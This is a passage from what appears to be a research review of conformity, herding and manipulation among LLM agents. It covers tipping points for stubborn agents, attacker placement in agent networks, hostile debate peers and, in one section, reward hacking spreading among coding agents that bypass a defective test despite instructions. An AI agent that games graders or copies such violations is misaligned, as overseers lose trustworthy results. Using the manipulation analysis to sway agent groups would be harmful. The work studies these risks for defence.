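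Each model populated 17 worlds. The 1,440 agents in the independent world saw no counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw titles in random order with counts beside them. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the agents also saw the counts, but the titles with the highest counts came first.

Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by how much the songs' shares of recommendations differed from their shares in the independent world. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. If all 48 songs were equally popular in the independent world and the agents in another world spread their recommendations evenly over only 24 of them, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69.

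On average, the LLM populations diverged about nine times as far as the human participants under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Sorting the songs by popularity increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models, but the ratio fell because human divergence increased by a larger factor. Part of the human increase may come from list position rather than popularity, since people strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when its order was random. Most of the models hardly did, so Hashemi and colleagues suspect that they have understated the difference between LLMs and people.

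Models that reason at length before answering diverged less than half as far as the others. Under strong influence, GPT-5 nearly matched the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence.

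Early agents had a lasting effect. A song's share among the first 30 agents predicted its share among the remaining 690 better than its independent appeal did, in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 of them under weak influence. Among people, this was true only under strong influence.

Human herds also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The average rank correlation between the two rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the LLM worlds, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

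Agents could choose only four songs, which may partly explain why the LLM herds persisted. A song that nobody selects cannot receive a recommendation, so agents who pick the four songs with the highest counts produce no evidence about the other 44. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark. People listened to music and downloaded as many songs as they liked, while agents read lyrics and assessed exactly four songs. Only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from these differences. The agents in each LLM world were also copies of a single model. They could not talk to one another and had no incentive to conform or to be accurate. Herds might still correct themselves in runs with more than 720 agents.

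We can also learn little about discounting from this design. Agents saw how many others had recommended a song, but never that someone had read the lyrics and declined, so we can't tell whether agents give acceptances and refusals equal weight. Matters of taste have no correct answer, so copying more than people do isn't necessarily a mistake.

### How LLM agents compare with Bayes' rule

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) proved in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* that a sequence of LLM agents must form an information cascade and herd, even if they share a finite number of private observations. In their design, the language model only turns a text, such as a product review, into a simple observation. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule and chooses the action. The theorem applies to agents built to be Bayesian, and it doesn't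 show that an ordinary LLM would weigh other agents' choices correctly. They also derived a test of whether an existing model behaves like a Bayesian with limited attention, and applied it to a model classifying hate speech.

Measurements show that ordinary models depart from Bayes' rule in consistent ways. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents decided in turn whether to buy a new car. Each agent saw the earlier choices and a private message of known accuracy, then stated its belief about the car. The agents reacted too little to messages that agreed with their existing beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them. They also needed stronger public evidence than a Bayesian would before they stopped using their private messages.

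This seems to conflict with the Music Lab results, where LLM agents followed others more than people did. But the agents choosing cars had a private message directly relevant to the question, while the agents choosing songs started with only a list of titles. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* offers some evidence that the quality of an agent's own information affects how much it follows others.

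*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a version of the cascade task. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy, then chose between two diagnoses, two verdicts or two types of investment. The study estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule prescribes. The last two columns below convert these weights into the accuracy a Bayesian would have to assume to behave the same way.

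| Stated accuracy | Weight on own clue | Weight on an adviser | Own clue treated as | Adviser treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (verdicts) | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% accurate | 58% accurate |
| 66.7% (diagnoses) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% accurate | 61% accurate |
| 70% (investments) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% accurate | 65% accurate |

The models gave an adviser almost twice the weight of their own clue when clues were nearly uninformative, but they trusted their own clue more when clues were most accurate. The weight of 1.55 is a small error, equivalent to treating a 55% accurate adviser as 58% accurate. Each accuracy level appeared with only one story, so the wording of the stories may explain some of the differences between levels. The models gave human and AI advisers the same weight.

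When the evidence was evenly balanced, the LLMs followed their own clue in 40% of the verdicts, 54% of the diagnoses and 61% of the investments. A coin toss comes closest to these rates among the tie-breaking rules in the cascade models, but no rule matches them exactly.

An agent can also fail to learn from others because their choices reveal too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested LLMs on an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. A long wait suggests that others have bought, so consumers who don't know the product's quality can use the wait to help judge it. No model reproduced all the human results. Some models failed even in the easier role of the informed consumer, who only has to buy when the payoff is high enough. These failures made the wait less informative for the other consumers.

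### Predicting a group from one agent

Knowing how one agent responds to others can be enough to predict what a whole network will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model, mistral:7b, whether it would share a political post that m of the k accounts it followed had supported. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of m and k to estimate f(m, k), the probability of a yes.

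They then simulated networks of 1,000 LLM agents in which a few agents shared the post at the start. The others decided afresh whenever another of their contacts shared it, and no agent could take back a share. The chance that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore one minus the chance that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

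For example, if an agent had a 10% chance of sharing a post at each of three exposures, F, its chance of sharing at least once, would be 27%. With F as an input, an existing theory of network cascades closely predicted the size of the LLM cascades, including the fraction of agents that had to share a post initially for it to spread to most of the network.

The prediction worked only when the measurement included the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When it saw 20 of 100 share, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Averaging over these differences made cascades look too easy to start in most cases. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged response predicted that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. In the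 LLM simulations, about 6% to 15% of the agents had to share initially to set one off.

For agents with many contacts, f(m, k) sometimes fell slightly as m rose, so a little more support made a single decision to share less likely. In models of averaging and copying, more support never has this effect. The dips made no difference in Baumann and Starnini's simulations, where agents got another chance to share at every exposure, so F could only rise. But if each agent decided only once, after seeing the final count, extra support could reduce sharing. Baumann and Starnini tested only one model, with one prompt and four posts.

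El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied agents that exchange arguments as well as votes. They ran more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, for eight rounds. Each group discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement, and each message gave the sender's position and one reason for it. They then fitted a formula from the physics of magnets, in which the chance that an agent gives a certain answer depends on its own leaning and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' current answers. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula predicted an agent's next answer with 75% to 86% accuracy, using a measure that gives 50% for always predicting no change.

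On the mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer had the most influence. Based on the sum of the fitted weights, a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer, depending on the model. Wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. The extra influence may come from better arguments or from listeners who had already partly worked out the solution. The formula can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include the content of the messages.

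A manipulator arguing for a wrong answer would therefore start at a slight disadvantage, at least where agents can check its reasons. That disadvantage doesn't apply to political statements. In three of the four models, groups drifted to the right over the eight rounds with no manipulator present. An experiment with manipulators therefore needs a matching group without them, or researchers could mistake this drift for the manipulators' influence.

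### Do agents discount unreliable peers?

El and colleagues also labelled each agent's neighbours as friendly or unfriendly and put the two groups' messages in separate inboxes. The fitted weights show how much an unfriendly neighbour's answer counts relative to a friendly one's.

| Model | Mathematics problems | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.58 | 0.20 |
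| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.14 |

All four models discounted unfriendly neighbours, some heavily, but rarely moved away from their views. GPT-4o-mini on political statements is the clear exception. A manipulator whom these agents regarded as unfriendly would push them towards the opposite view, although it would take about six such manipulators to offset one friendly neighbour. This kind of backfire requires only a label that identifies the manipulator, not Bayesian reasoning.

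A peer's past record has a weaker effect than these labels. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built KAIROS, a benchmark in which a model answers quiz questions after seeing simulated peers' answers. The model also sees earlier rounds, which show how often each peer agreed with it. The researchers call this the peer's trust level.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept only 54.0% of its initially correct answers when peers who had always agreed with it backed a plausible wrong answer, and 67.5% when the opposing peers had never agreed with it before. With supportive peers, it kept 99.2% and 95.4% respectively. Opposition therefore lowered the share it kept by 45 percentage points when the peers were trusted and by 28 when they were distrusted, so even complete distrust reduced the peers' influence by less than two fifths.

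Distrust also made the model worse at accepting corrections. It fixed 72.5% of its mistakes when fully trusted peers gave the right answer and 67.1% when distrusted peers did. The trust level records agreement with the model, not accuracy, so a model that is often wrong will come to distrust peers who were right.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared good and bad influence more directly. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw six simulated peers' answers and then answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

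| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers therefore raised harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful ones by only 19. Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The peers gave only answers, without reasons, and that may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not to help it solve a problem. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder. The first explanation would help reconcile their results with those of El and colleagues, whose agents did give reasons.

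Models varied widely around the average. Faced with six wrong peers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. But Gemma also corrected just 5.0% of its mistakes when six peers were right. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, which found that measures to make models resist wrong peers generally also made them less receptive to right ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on harder questions and on questions of fact.

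Models also rely on signs of reliability that prove nothing. When Qu and colleagues gave some peers titles such as "team leader", the models moved towards those peers' answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. A manipulator that can choose its own title could exploit this.

Some studies warn the agents or train them to recognise bad peers. A prompt in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) asks each agent to assume that up to a given number of responses may be malicious or unreliable, and shows it a reliability score for each peer. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) pairs a model with one peer that is always right and one that is always wrong, and lets it see their past answers. Reinforcement learning made models better at using the peers' responses in mathematics and programming. A warning can also make agents cautious in the wrong way. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*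 (2026) points out that an agent let down by a partner may pay for redundant tests while ignoring useful evidence from their ordinary work together.

### The missing test

All of these tests measure whether an agent discounts a particular peer or peers in general. Poojary and Berry's learners discount only the action that could be fake. General suspicion, like that in the prompt about malicious responses, weakens the evidence from purchases and refusals equally, so one purchase and one refusal still cancel out. No published experiment appears to have measured whether LLM agents discount only the action that could be fake.

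Such an experiment would be simple to run. It would give an agent a 70% accurate private signal, show it one earlier choice, and tell it that 10% of arrivals always buy. An agent with a low signal that sees a purchase should put the chance that the item is good at 45.8%, while an agent with a high signal that sees a refusal should put it at 50%. That four-point gap may be hard to detect, but it grows to ten points if 30% of arrivals always buy, because the estimate after a purchase drops to 40% and the estimate after a refusal stays the same.

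Even agents that discounted purchases perfectly might not reproduce Theorem 2, Poojary and Berry's result that a small enough share of manipulators always backfires. The theorem requires learners to give an earlier agent's revealed signal exactly the same weight as their own, which the nine models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* didn't do. Suppose a queue of learners acted strictly on those models' average weights and also discounted purchases correctly.

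With 70% accurate signals, an earlier agent's choice would count 0.83 times as much as a learner's own signal. After one purchase and one refusal, another refusal would bring the evidence to about −0.83, too little to start a refusal cascade. The loss that Theorem 2 predicts would disappear, and a 1% share of manipulators would raise a bad item's chance of a buying cascade from 15.5% to 16.4%.

With 66.7% accurate signals, learners would give an earlier agent's choice 1.17 times as much weight as their own signal. Without manipulators, everyone would copy the first agent, and a bad item would succeed 33% of the time. Manipulators would raise this to 38% as their share approached 7%. Just above that share, one purchase would no longer outweigh a learner's low signal, but one refusal would still outweigh a high signal. The bad item's chance of success would then fall to 19%, compared with 33%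 without manipulators.

A small difference in how much agents trust one another could therefore determine whether a few manipulators help or hurt their own cause. The switch between the two would be less sudden with real agents, because the nine models' choices in balanced cases were very inconsistent.

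## What happens when stubborn agents are put among LLM agents?

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added stubborn agents to groups of 50 LLM agents and measured how many it took to change the group's opinion. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from renewable energy against fossil fuels to pizza against pasta. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of every other agent's current opinion and named the opinion it supported. The agents had no memory, did not see their own earlier answers and exchanged no arguments, so only the number of agents on each side could sway them.

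### How strongly do LLM agents follow a majority?

Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent picks A fits the formula

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and at β = 0 the agents answer at random. The number h is the model's bias, which is positive if it leans towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, an agent picks A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 17% of the time when three quarters of them hold B.

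A group with these values can settle into one of two states. Either about 99% of its members hold A, in line with their bias, or about 96% hold B, against it. The group reaches the second state if more than about 60% of its members start with B, and the first if fewer do. De Marzo and colleagues call the second state "misaligned", which for pizza and pasta means only that most members hold the option they are biased against.

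The state that goes against the bias can last only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this limit is 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within it for the model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked the limit by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side they leaned against, and it correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

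Prompt wording also matters. Five different introductions all produced the same S-shaped curve, but some moved an opinion pair across the limit, so a group that recovers under one prompt may stay stuck under another.

### Working out the tipping point

Suppose there are N learners and N_s stubborn agents, all holding B, and let z = N_s/N. This is a ratio to the learners, not a share of the whole group, so z = 0.5 means that a third of all agents are stubborn. If m is the balance among the learners, the balance across the whole group is

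M = (m − z)/(1 + z).

Learners respond to M, because they can't tell which agents are stubborn. In a large group, their own balance stops changing when

m = tanh[β(M + h)].

With few stubborn agents, this equation has a stable solution in which most learners hold A, and an unstable one that marks how much support A can lose before the group slides to B. Adding stubborn agents brings the two solutions closer until they meet and disappear. They meet when the right-hand side changes exactly as fast as m does, so that β(1 − m²)/(1 + z) = 1. This gives

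z = β(1 − m²) − 1,

and substituting it into the previous equation leaves

1/(1 − m) − artanh(m) = β(1 − h).

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.8, which gives m = 0.60 and so a tipping point of z = 0.28. With 50 learners, it takes at least 15 stubborn agents to tip the group. At the tipping point, stubborn agents make up about 22% of the whole group.

Four fifths of the learners still hold A just before that point. Just after it, a majority for A is no longer stable, and support for A falls to about 3%. Someone watching only the learners' opinions would see a modest decline and then a collapse.

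De Marzo and colleagues observed tipping points close to those the theory predicted across models and opinion pairs. In some cases, less than 10% of agents being stubborn was enough to tip the group. Tipping depends on the balance of opinions that a learner sees, so a small minority can also tip a group if it produces a large share of the visible messages.

### Pressure that outlasts the agents applying it

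Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on past pressure as well as present pressure. Iron, for example, can stay magnetised after the magnet is gone. In the worked case, 15 stubborn agents move the learners to B, and the learners stay there when all 15 leave. Bringing them back to A takes six stubborn agents for A. With ten stubborn agents for B, the learners could be on either side, depending on whether there had earlier been 15. The agents' current opinions preserve the effect of the earlier pressure, even though no individual agent remembers anything.

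A stronger bias removes this lasting effect. If h is 0.3 and β is still 2, it takes about 27 stubborn agents to move the 50 learners to B. The learners return to A by themselves once fewer than six stubborn agents are left.

Two of De Marzo and colleagues' runs show the same contrast. In one run, on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 learners to the view the model leaned against, and the learners kept that view after the stubborn agents were gone. In the other, on renewable versus non-renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, although they outnumbered the learners by more than four to one. To predict how much lasting damage manipulators will do, we therefore need to know how strongly the learners lean the other way, as well as how many manipulators there are.

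The researchers also changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The group switched at different points in each direction, as hysteresis predicts. Part of that gap may come from the speed of the test, which allowed only 50 update steps after each change. If a step is one agent's answer, each learner had only about one chance to respond. The runs in which the stubborn agents left altogether are better evidence of a lasting change.

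### Where the stubborn agent sits

LLM agents usually work in smaller groups and exchange reasons as well as answers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The questions tested common sense or asked which software tool suited a task. One agent in each group was told to defend a wrong answer and rebut the others. After every round, each agent stated how likely it thought each answer was.

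The Friedkin–Johnsen equation described these discussions well, although the agents had not been told to follow it. In this equation, each learner averages its neighbours' opinions but also gives some weight to its own first opinion. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the stated probabilities, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted it only to the first rounds and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%.

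The attacker's position made a large difference. The researchers took questions that all the learners would have answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how often a learner that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, averaged over six models, this happened in

- 65% of cases when the attacker was at the hub of a star, where every message passes through one agent,
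- 33% when all the agents could talk to one another, and
- 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star.

The hub is so powerful because the other agents hear only from it. An attacker at the edge must first persuade the hub, which also hears from the honest agents.

These averages combine models that differed widely. When learners of medium stubbornness and persuasiveness faced a very stubborn and persuasive attacker, the rate across the three arrangements was 49% for Ministral 3 14B and 9% for GPT-OSS-120B.

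Abedini and colleagues also derived the conditions under which the attacker takes over, meaning that its opinion accounts for more than half of the group's final average. Let ψ be the weight that a learner's settled opinion gives to its peers, with the rest going to its own first opinion. In a group of N agents, an attacker at the hub takes over if

ψ > (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)),

which is 0.4 for six agents. When everyone can talk to everyone, the attacker takes over if the share of attention that each learner gives it, w, satisfies

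w > [(N − 2)/N] × [(1 − ψ)/ψ].

The next table applies their formulas to learners with ψ = 0.8 that listen equally to everyone they hear from. It shows how much of the final average comes from the attacker.

| Agents in the group | Attacker at the hub | Everyone connected | Attacker at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.0% | 67.9% | 55.2% |
| 6 | 83.3% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 44.3% | 30.9% |

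So a single attacker takes over the connected group of six but not the group of eight. These percentages somewhat overstate the attacker's influence, because the average includes its own opinion. In a group of four, the attacker's opinion makes up a quarter of the average even if it persuades no one.

### What a larger group changes

In the experiments too, increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made the attack less successful. The increase helped least when the attacker was at the hub, as expected from the table. A larger group also doesn't protect learners if the attacker keeps the same share of their attention. If every learner in a connected group gives the attacker half of its attention and ψ is 0.8, the attacker's share of the result stays at about two thirds however many agents join. A persuasive or very talkative attacker might keep that much attention.

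De Marzo and colleagues found that larger groups were, if anything, slightly easier to tip. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose, while the models' own biases tended to weaken. This is compatible with the finding about a single attacker, because it concerns a fixed ratio of stubborn agents to learners. At a tipping point of 0.28, it takes 15 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50 learners and about 142 to tip a group of 500. Adding honest agents therefore helps against an attacker who can place only a limited number of agents, but not against one who can add more as the group grows.

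Group size can also change the outcome when nobody is stubborn. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups.

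GPT-4o agents with no preference between the words "White" and "African" still tended to agree on "African". They did so 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

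In an earlier study of the same game (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed that a committed minority that always used a different word could overturn a convention the other agents had already adopted. The newer results suggest that the minority's chances depend heavily on which word it backs. Flint and colleagues calculated that for many combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the less favoured word is unstable in a very large group, so a few agents committed to the favoured word might be enough to undo it. Where agreement on either word is stable, a minority would have to pass a tipping point first.

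Adding ten committed agents to a group of 24 also makes the group larger, and size alone can change which word wins. So a fair test needs a control group with the same total number of agents.

### Numbers, length and quality of argument

An agent that consults others before answering a user faces a different kind of pressure, because it decides only once. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the answers and reasons of five peers running on the same model. The number of peers arguing for the same wrong answer varied from zero to five.

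The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on questions that describe two people of different gender identities. The questions don't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is always that nobody can tell.

| Hostile peers out of five | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 91.4% | 95.2% |
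| 3 | 82.7% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 61.2% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

The accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemma hardly changed when a minority of their peers were hostile, then fell quickly once a majority were. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy declined more steadily. o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, followed the same pattern as GPT-4o. On similar questions about race, its accuracy was 98.6% with two hostile peers, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

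With three hostile peers backing one wrong answer, a simple majority vote among the peers would have been wrong every time, while these three agents were right in about four cases out of five. The prompt also told the agents to base their decisions on the other agents' responses and not to explain their reasons, and nothing warned them that a peer might be hostile. Agreeing with several apparently competent peers is often sensible under those conditions, so the figures are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it knew of the risk.

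A single hostile peer could do more damage by writing more. On questions where the text did settle the answer, Qwen2.5 14B was right 81.4% of the time when the hostile peer gave a one-sentence reason and 71.9% when it wrote three paragraphs. A second hostile peer with a one-sentence reason lowered accuracy further, to 65.1%. But on difficult exam questions, three paragraphs lowered the same model's accuracy by less than two points, so writing more is not a reliable substitute for adding hostile peers.

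Better arguments didn't always help the attacker either. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, placed one hostile agent in three-agent debates and varied its case from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. They used GPT-4.1 agents and tested each version on 100 hard mathematics problems. Among problems that both honest agents had solved at the start, at least one of the two had switched to a wrong answer by the end in 7.5% when the attacker gave no reasons, in 5.4% and 5.8% with the two intermediate versions, and in 10.0% with the full derivation. GPT-4.1 can check a derivation, so persuasive arguments may matter more on questions where it can't check the reasoning.

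In their main experiment, the third member of a debate was another copy of the same model, an honest agent running on a different model, or a hostile agent running on that other model. The table shows how often the original model's agents were right after the final round.

| Agents and problems | Third agent is the same model | Third agent is different and honest | Third agent is different and hostile |
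|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, school arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

GPT-4.1 did hardly worse with a hostile agent than with a third copy of the same model. It mainly missed the improvement that an honest partner would have brought. The larger Llama model missed that improvement too, and its accuracy also fell to half of what it had been with three copies.

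An honest agent from another model family also helped when a hostile agent was already present. With two honest Llama 70B agents and one hostile one, the debate spoiled 30.8% of the problems that both honest agents had solved at the start. Replacing one honest Llama agent with GPT-OSS-120B reduced this to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. But GPT-OSS-120B is much better at mathematics, and its own answers count towards the 6.1%, so it isn't clear how much diversity adds beyond skill.

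### A violation that becomes a precedent

A hostile agent does not need to keep arguing if one of its actions stays on a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI coding agents whose tasks included a defective automated test. The agents were told not to get around the test, and they could report the problem instead. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted one violation that the grading system had accepted, then checked whether the other agents copied it.

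According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), 94% of the agents in one team experiment broke the rule after seeing an accepted violation, compared with 4% when the record contained only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, the rate of violations rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds. The six models tested across the 17 experiments differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that the test was defective in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted violation.

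The agents often wrote that they copied the violation because the grader had accepted it, so they were not simply imitating a colleague. One sentence explaining how the grader accepted work was enough to make some agents cheat when they worked alone and had no record to look at. The planted violation seems to have worked mainly as evidence of what the system permits, whereas a purchase in the cascade model is evidence of an item's quality. A learner that completely discounted the colleague's judgment might still copy the violation, because the grader had accepted it.

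Later rejections did not fully undo the effect. Newsroom America reports that in an experiment where a reviewing AI rejected nearly all improper solutions, 59 of 172 agents still submitted one. An honest agent's warning reduced cheating, but Vaid found that most agents cheated despite the warning once the record showed an accepted violation.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a much weaker influence when a peer only posted messages. In 60 teams that mixed models, 60.0% of agents cheated when the peer was silent and 71.7% when it encouraged cheating. Timing may partly explain why the influence was weaker. The peer posted only after every agent had run the tests once, and GPT agents never read its message because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed.

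### Did any of the manipulators backfire?

None of these experiments shows a clear case of overall backfire, although a few results point in that direction.

The most interesting result comes from debates between two honest GPT-4.1 agents and a hostile third running on the same model. Nilayam and colleagues compared the honest agents' answers with those from ordinary debates between three honest copies. Both setups ended with 1,173 correct answers. In 78 cases the honest agents were right only in the ordinary debate, and in another 78 only in the debate with the hostile agent. The researchers found that the hostile agent held the honest agents to its wrong answer in some debates, but in others it stopped them from talking each other out of a right one.

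The attack would backfire overall if the hostile agent protected more answers than it spoiled, because accuracy would then rise. In this test the two effects cancelled out. Some of the 78 protected answers may also be ordinary variation, since the same agents don't give identical answers every time they debate a problem. Comparing two debates without an attacker would show how many answers change anyway.

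Ko and colleagues report a few cases in which an agent was slightly more accurate with a hostile peer than without one. GPT-4o's accuracy on the ambiguous gender questions was 0.5 points higher with one hostile peer. Across the exam subjects, the largest gain of this kind was 1.3 points, or four questions out of 300. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Hostile peers that appealed to their own expertise, to logic or to emotion sometimes did slightly worse against Qwen2.5 7B than peers that argued plainly. Against Qwen2.5 14B, the same styles lowered the agent's accuracy on ambiguous questions by up to seven points.

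Honest agents that insist on the rules may also fail to sway their peers. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, 65.0% of agents cheated when a peer urged honesty, five percentage points more than when the peer was silent. There were too few teams to tell whether the message increased cheating, but it did not reduce it.

Most of these experiments were unlikely to show the kind of backfire that Poojary and Berry proved, because it depends on learners knowing how common manipulators are. The LLM agents generally lacked this information, so they had no reason to grow more suspicious as manipulators joined. De Marzo and colleagues' fitted rule also rules out backfire, since an extra supporter of B always makes a learner more likely to choose B.

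Some of the measures also could not have detected backfire. Abedini and colleagues counted only right answers that became wrong, on questions the group would have answered correctly without an attacker, so their figures would omit any question the attacker accidentally helped the group solve. The manipulators' share was also far above the range in which Poojary and Berry's theorem about small shares applies. One attacker among six agents is 17%, while overall backfire for a bad item at p = 0.7 stops once the share reaches about 2%.

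A direct test would put LLM agents in Poojary and Berry's queue and tell them the true share of manipulators. The best-known prediction, that a very small share backfires, would be the hardest to check. For a bad item at p = 0.7, the predicted loss from a 1% share is one percentage point. An experimenter would need about 20,000 queues with manipulators and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

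Two other predictions would take far fewer queues to test. Detecting the predicted drop between manipulator shares of 31% and 32% would take about 160 queues at each share. If the agents start with a 51% belief that the item is good, detecting the loss from a 5% share would take about 75 queues with manipulators and 75 without. Real LLM agents would probably make both drops less sharp, but an experiment of this size could show whether telling agents about manipulators is enough to make the manipulation backfire.

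## Can persistence give a manipulator away?

In Poojary and Berry's queue, each agent acts only once, so learners can discount purchases in general but not a particular buyer. AI agents often keep the same name from one task to the next, so one that answers every question the same way builds up a record that an honest agent would be unlikely to have. The others can learn to ignore that agent.

### What a run of identical answers reveals

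Suppose 10% of agents are fixed-action agents that always answer Y. The questions are independent and Y is right for half of them, so an honest agent says Y half the time. After n Ys and no Ns, the probability that an agent is a fixed-action agent is

π = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n).

This comes to 78% after five Ys and 99% after ten. A single N takes it to zero.

The agent's influence shrinks as π grows. If an honest agent is right 70% of the time and nobody learns the answers to earlier questions, this agent's next Y counts exactly as much as an anonymous purchase in a queue where a share π of arrivals are manipulators. The formula for the discount weight η therefore applies with π in place of ε.

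| Ys so far, with no N | Chance that the agent always says Y | Weight of its next Y (η) | Learner's belief in Y after hearing it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.80 | 66.4% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.67 | 63.8% |
| 3 | 47% | 0.34 | 57.2% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.12 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.004 | 50.1% |

Learners who do find out the answers can better judge whether an agent is a manipulator. If Y was right all five times, five Ys raise the probability that the agent is a manipulator only to 40%, since an honest agent could easily have said the same. If Y was wrong all five times, they raise it to 98%.

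The inference also depends on knowing how often an honest agent would say Y. For example, if a code reviewer's colleagues do good work, an honest reviewer might approve 90% of submissions. Ten approvals in a row then raise the probability that the reviewer is a manipulator only from 10% to 24%. Learners who wrongly assumed an honest approval rate of 50% would put it at 99%. They would make this mistake with about 35% of honest reviewers, the share who would approve ten submissions in a row.

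### From lost influence to backfire

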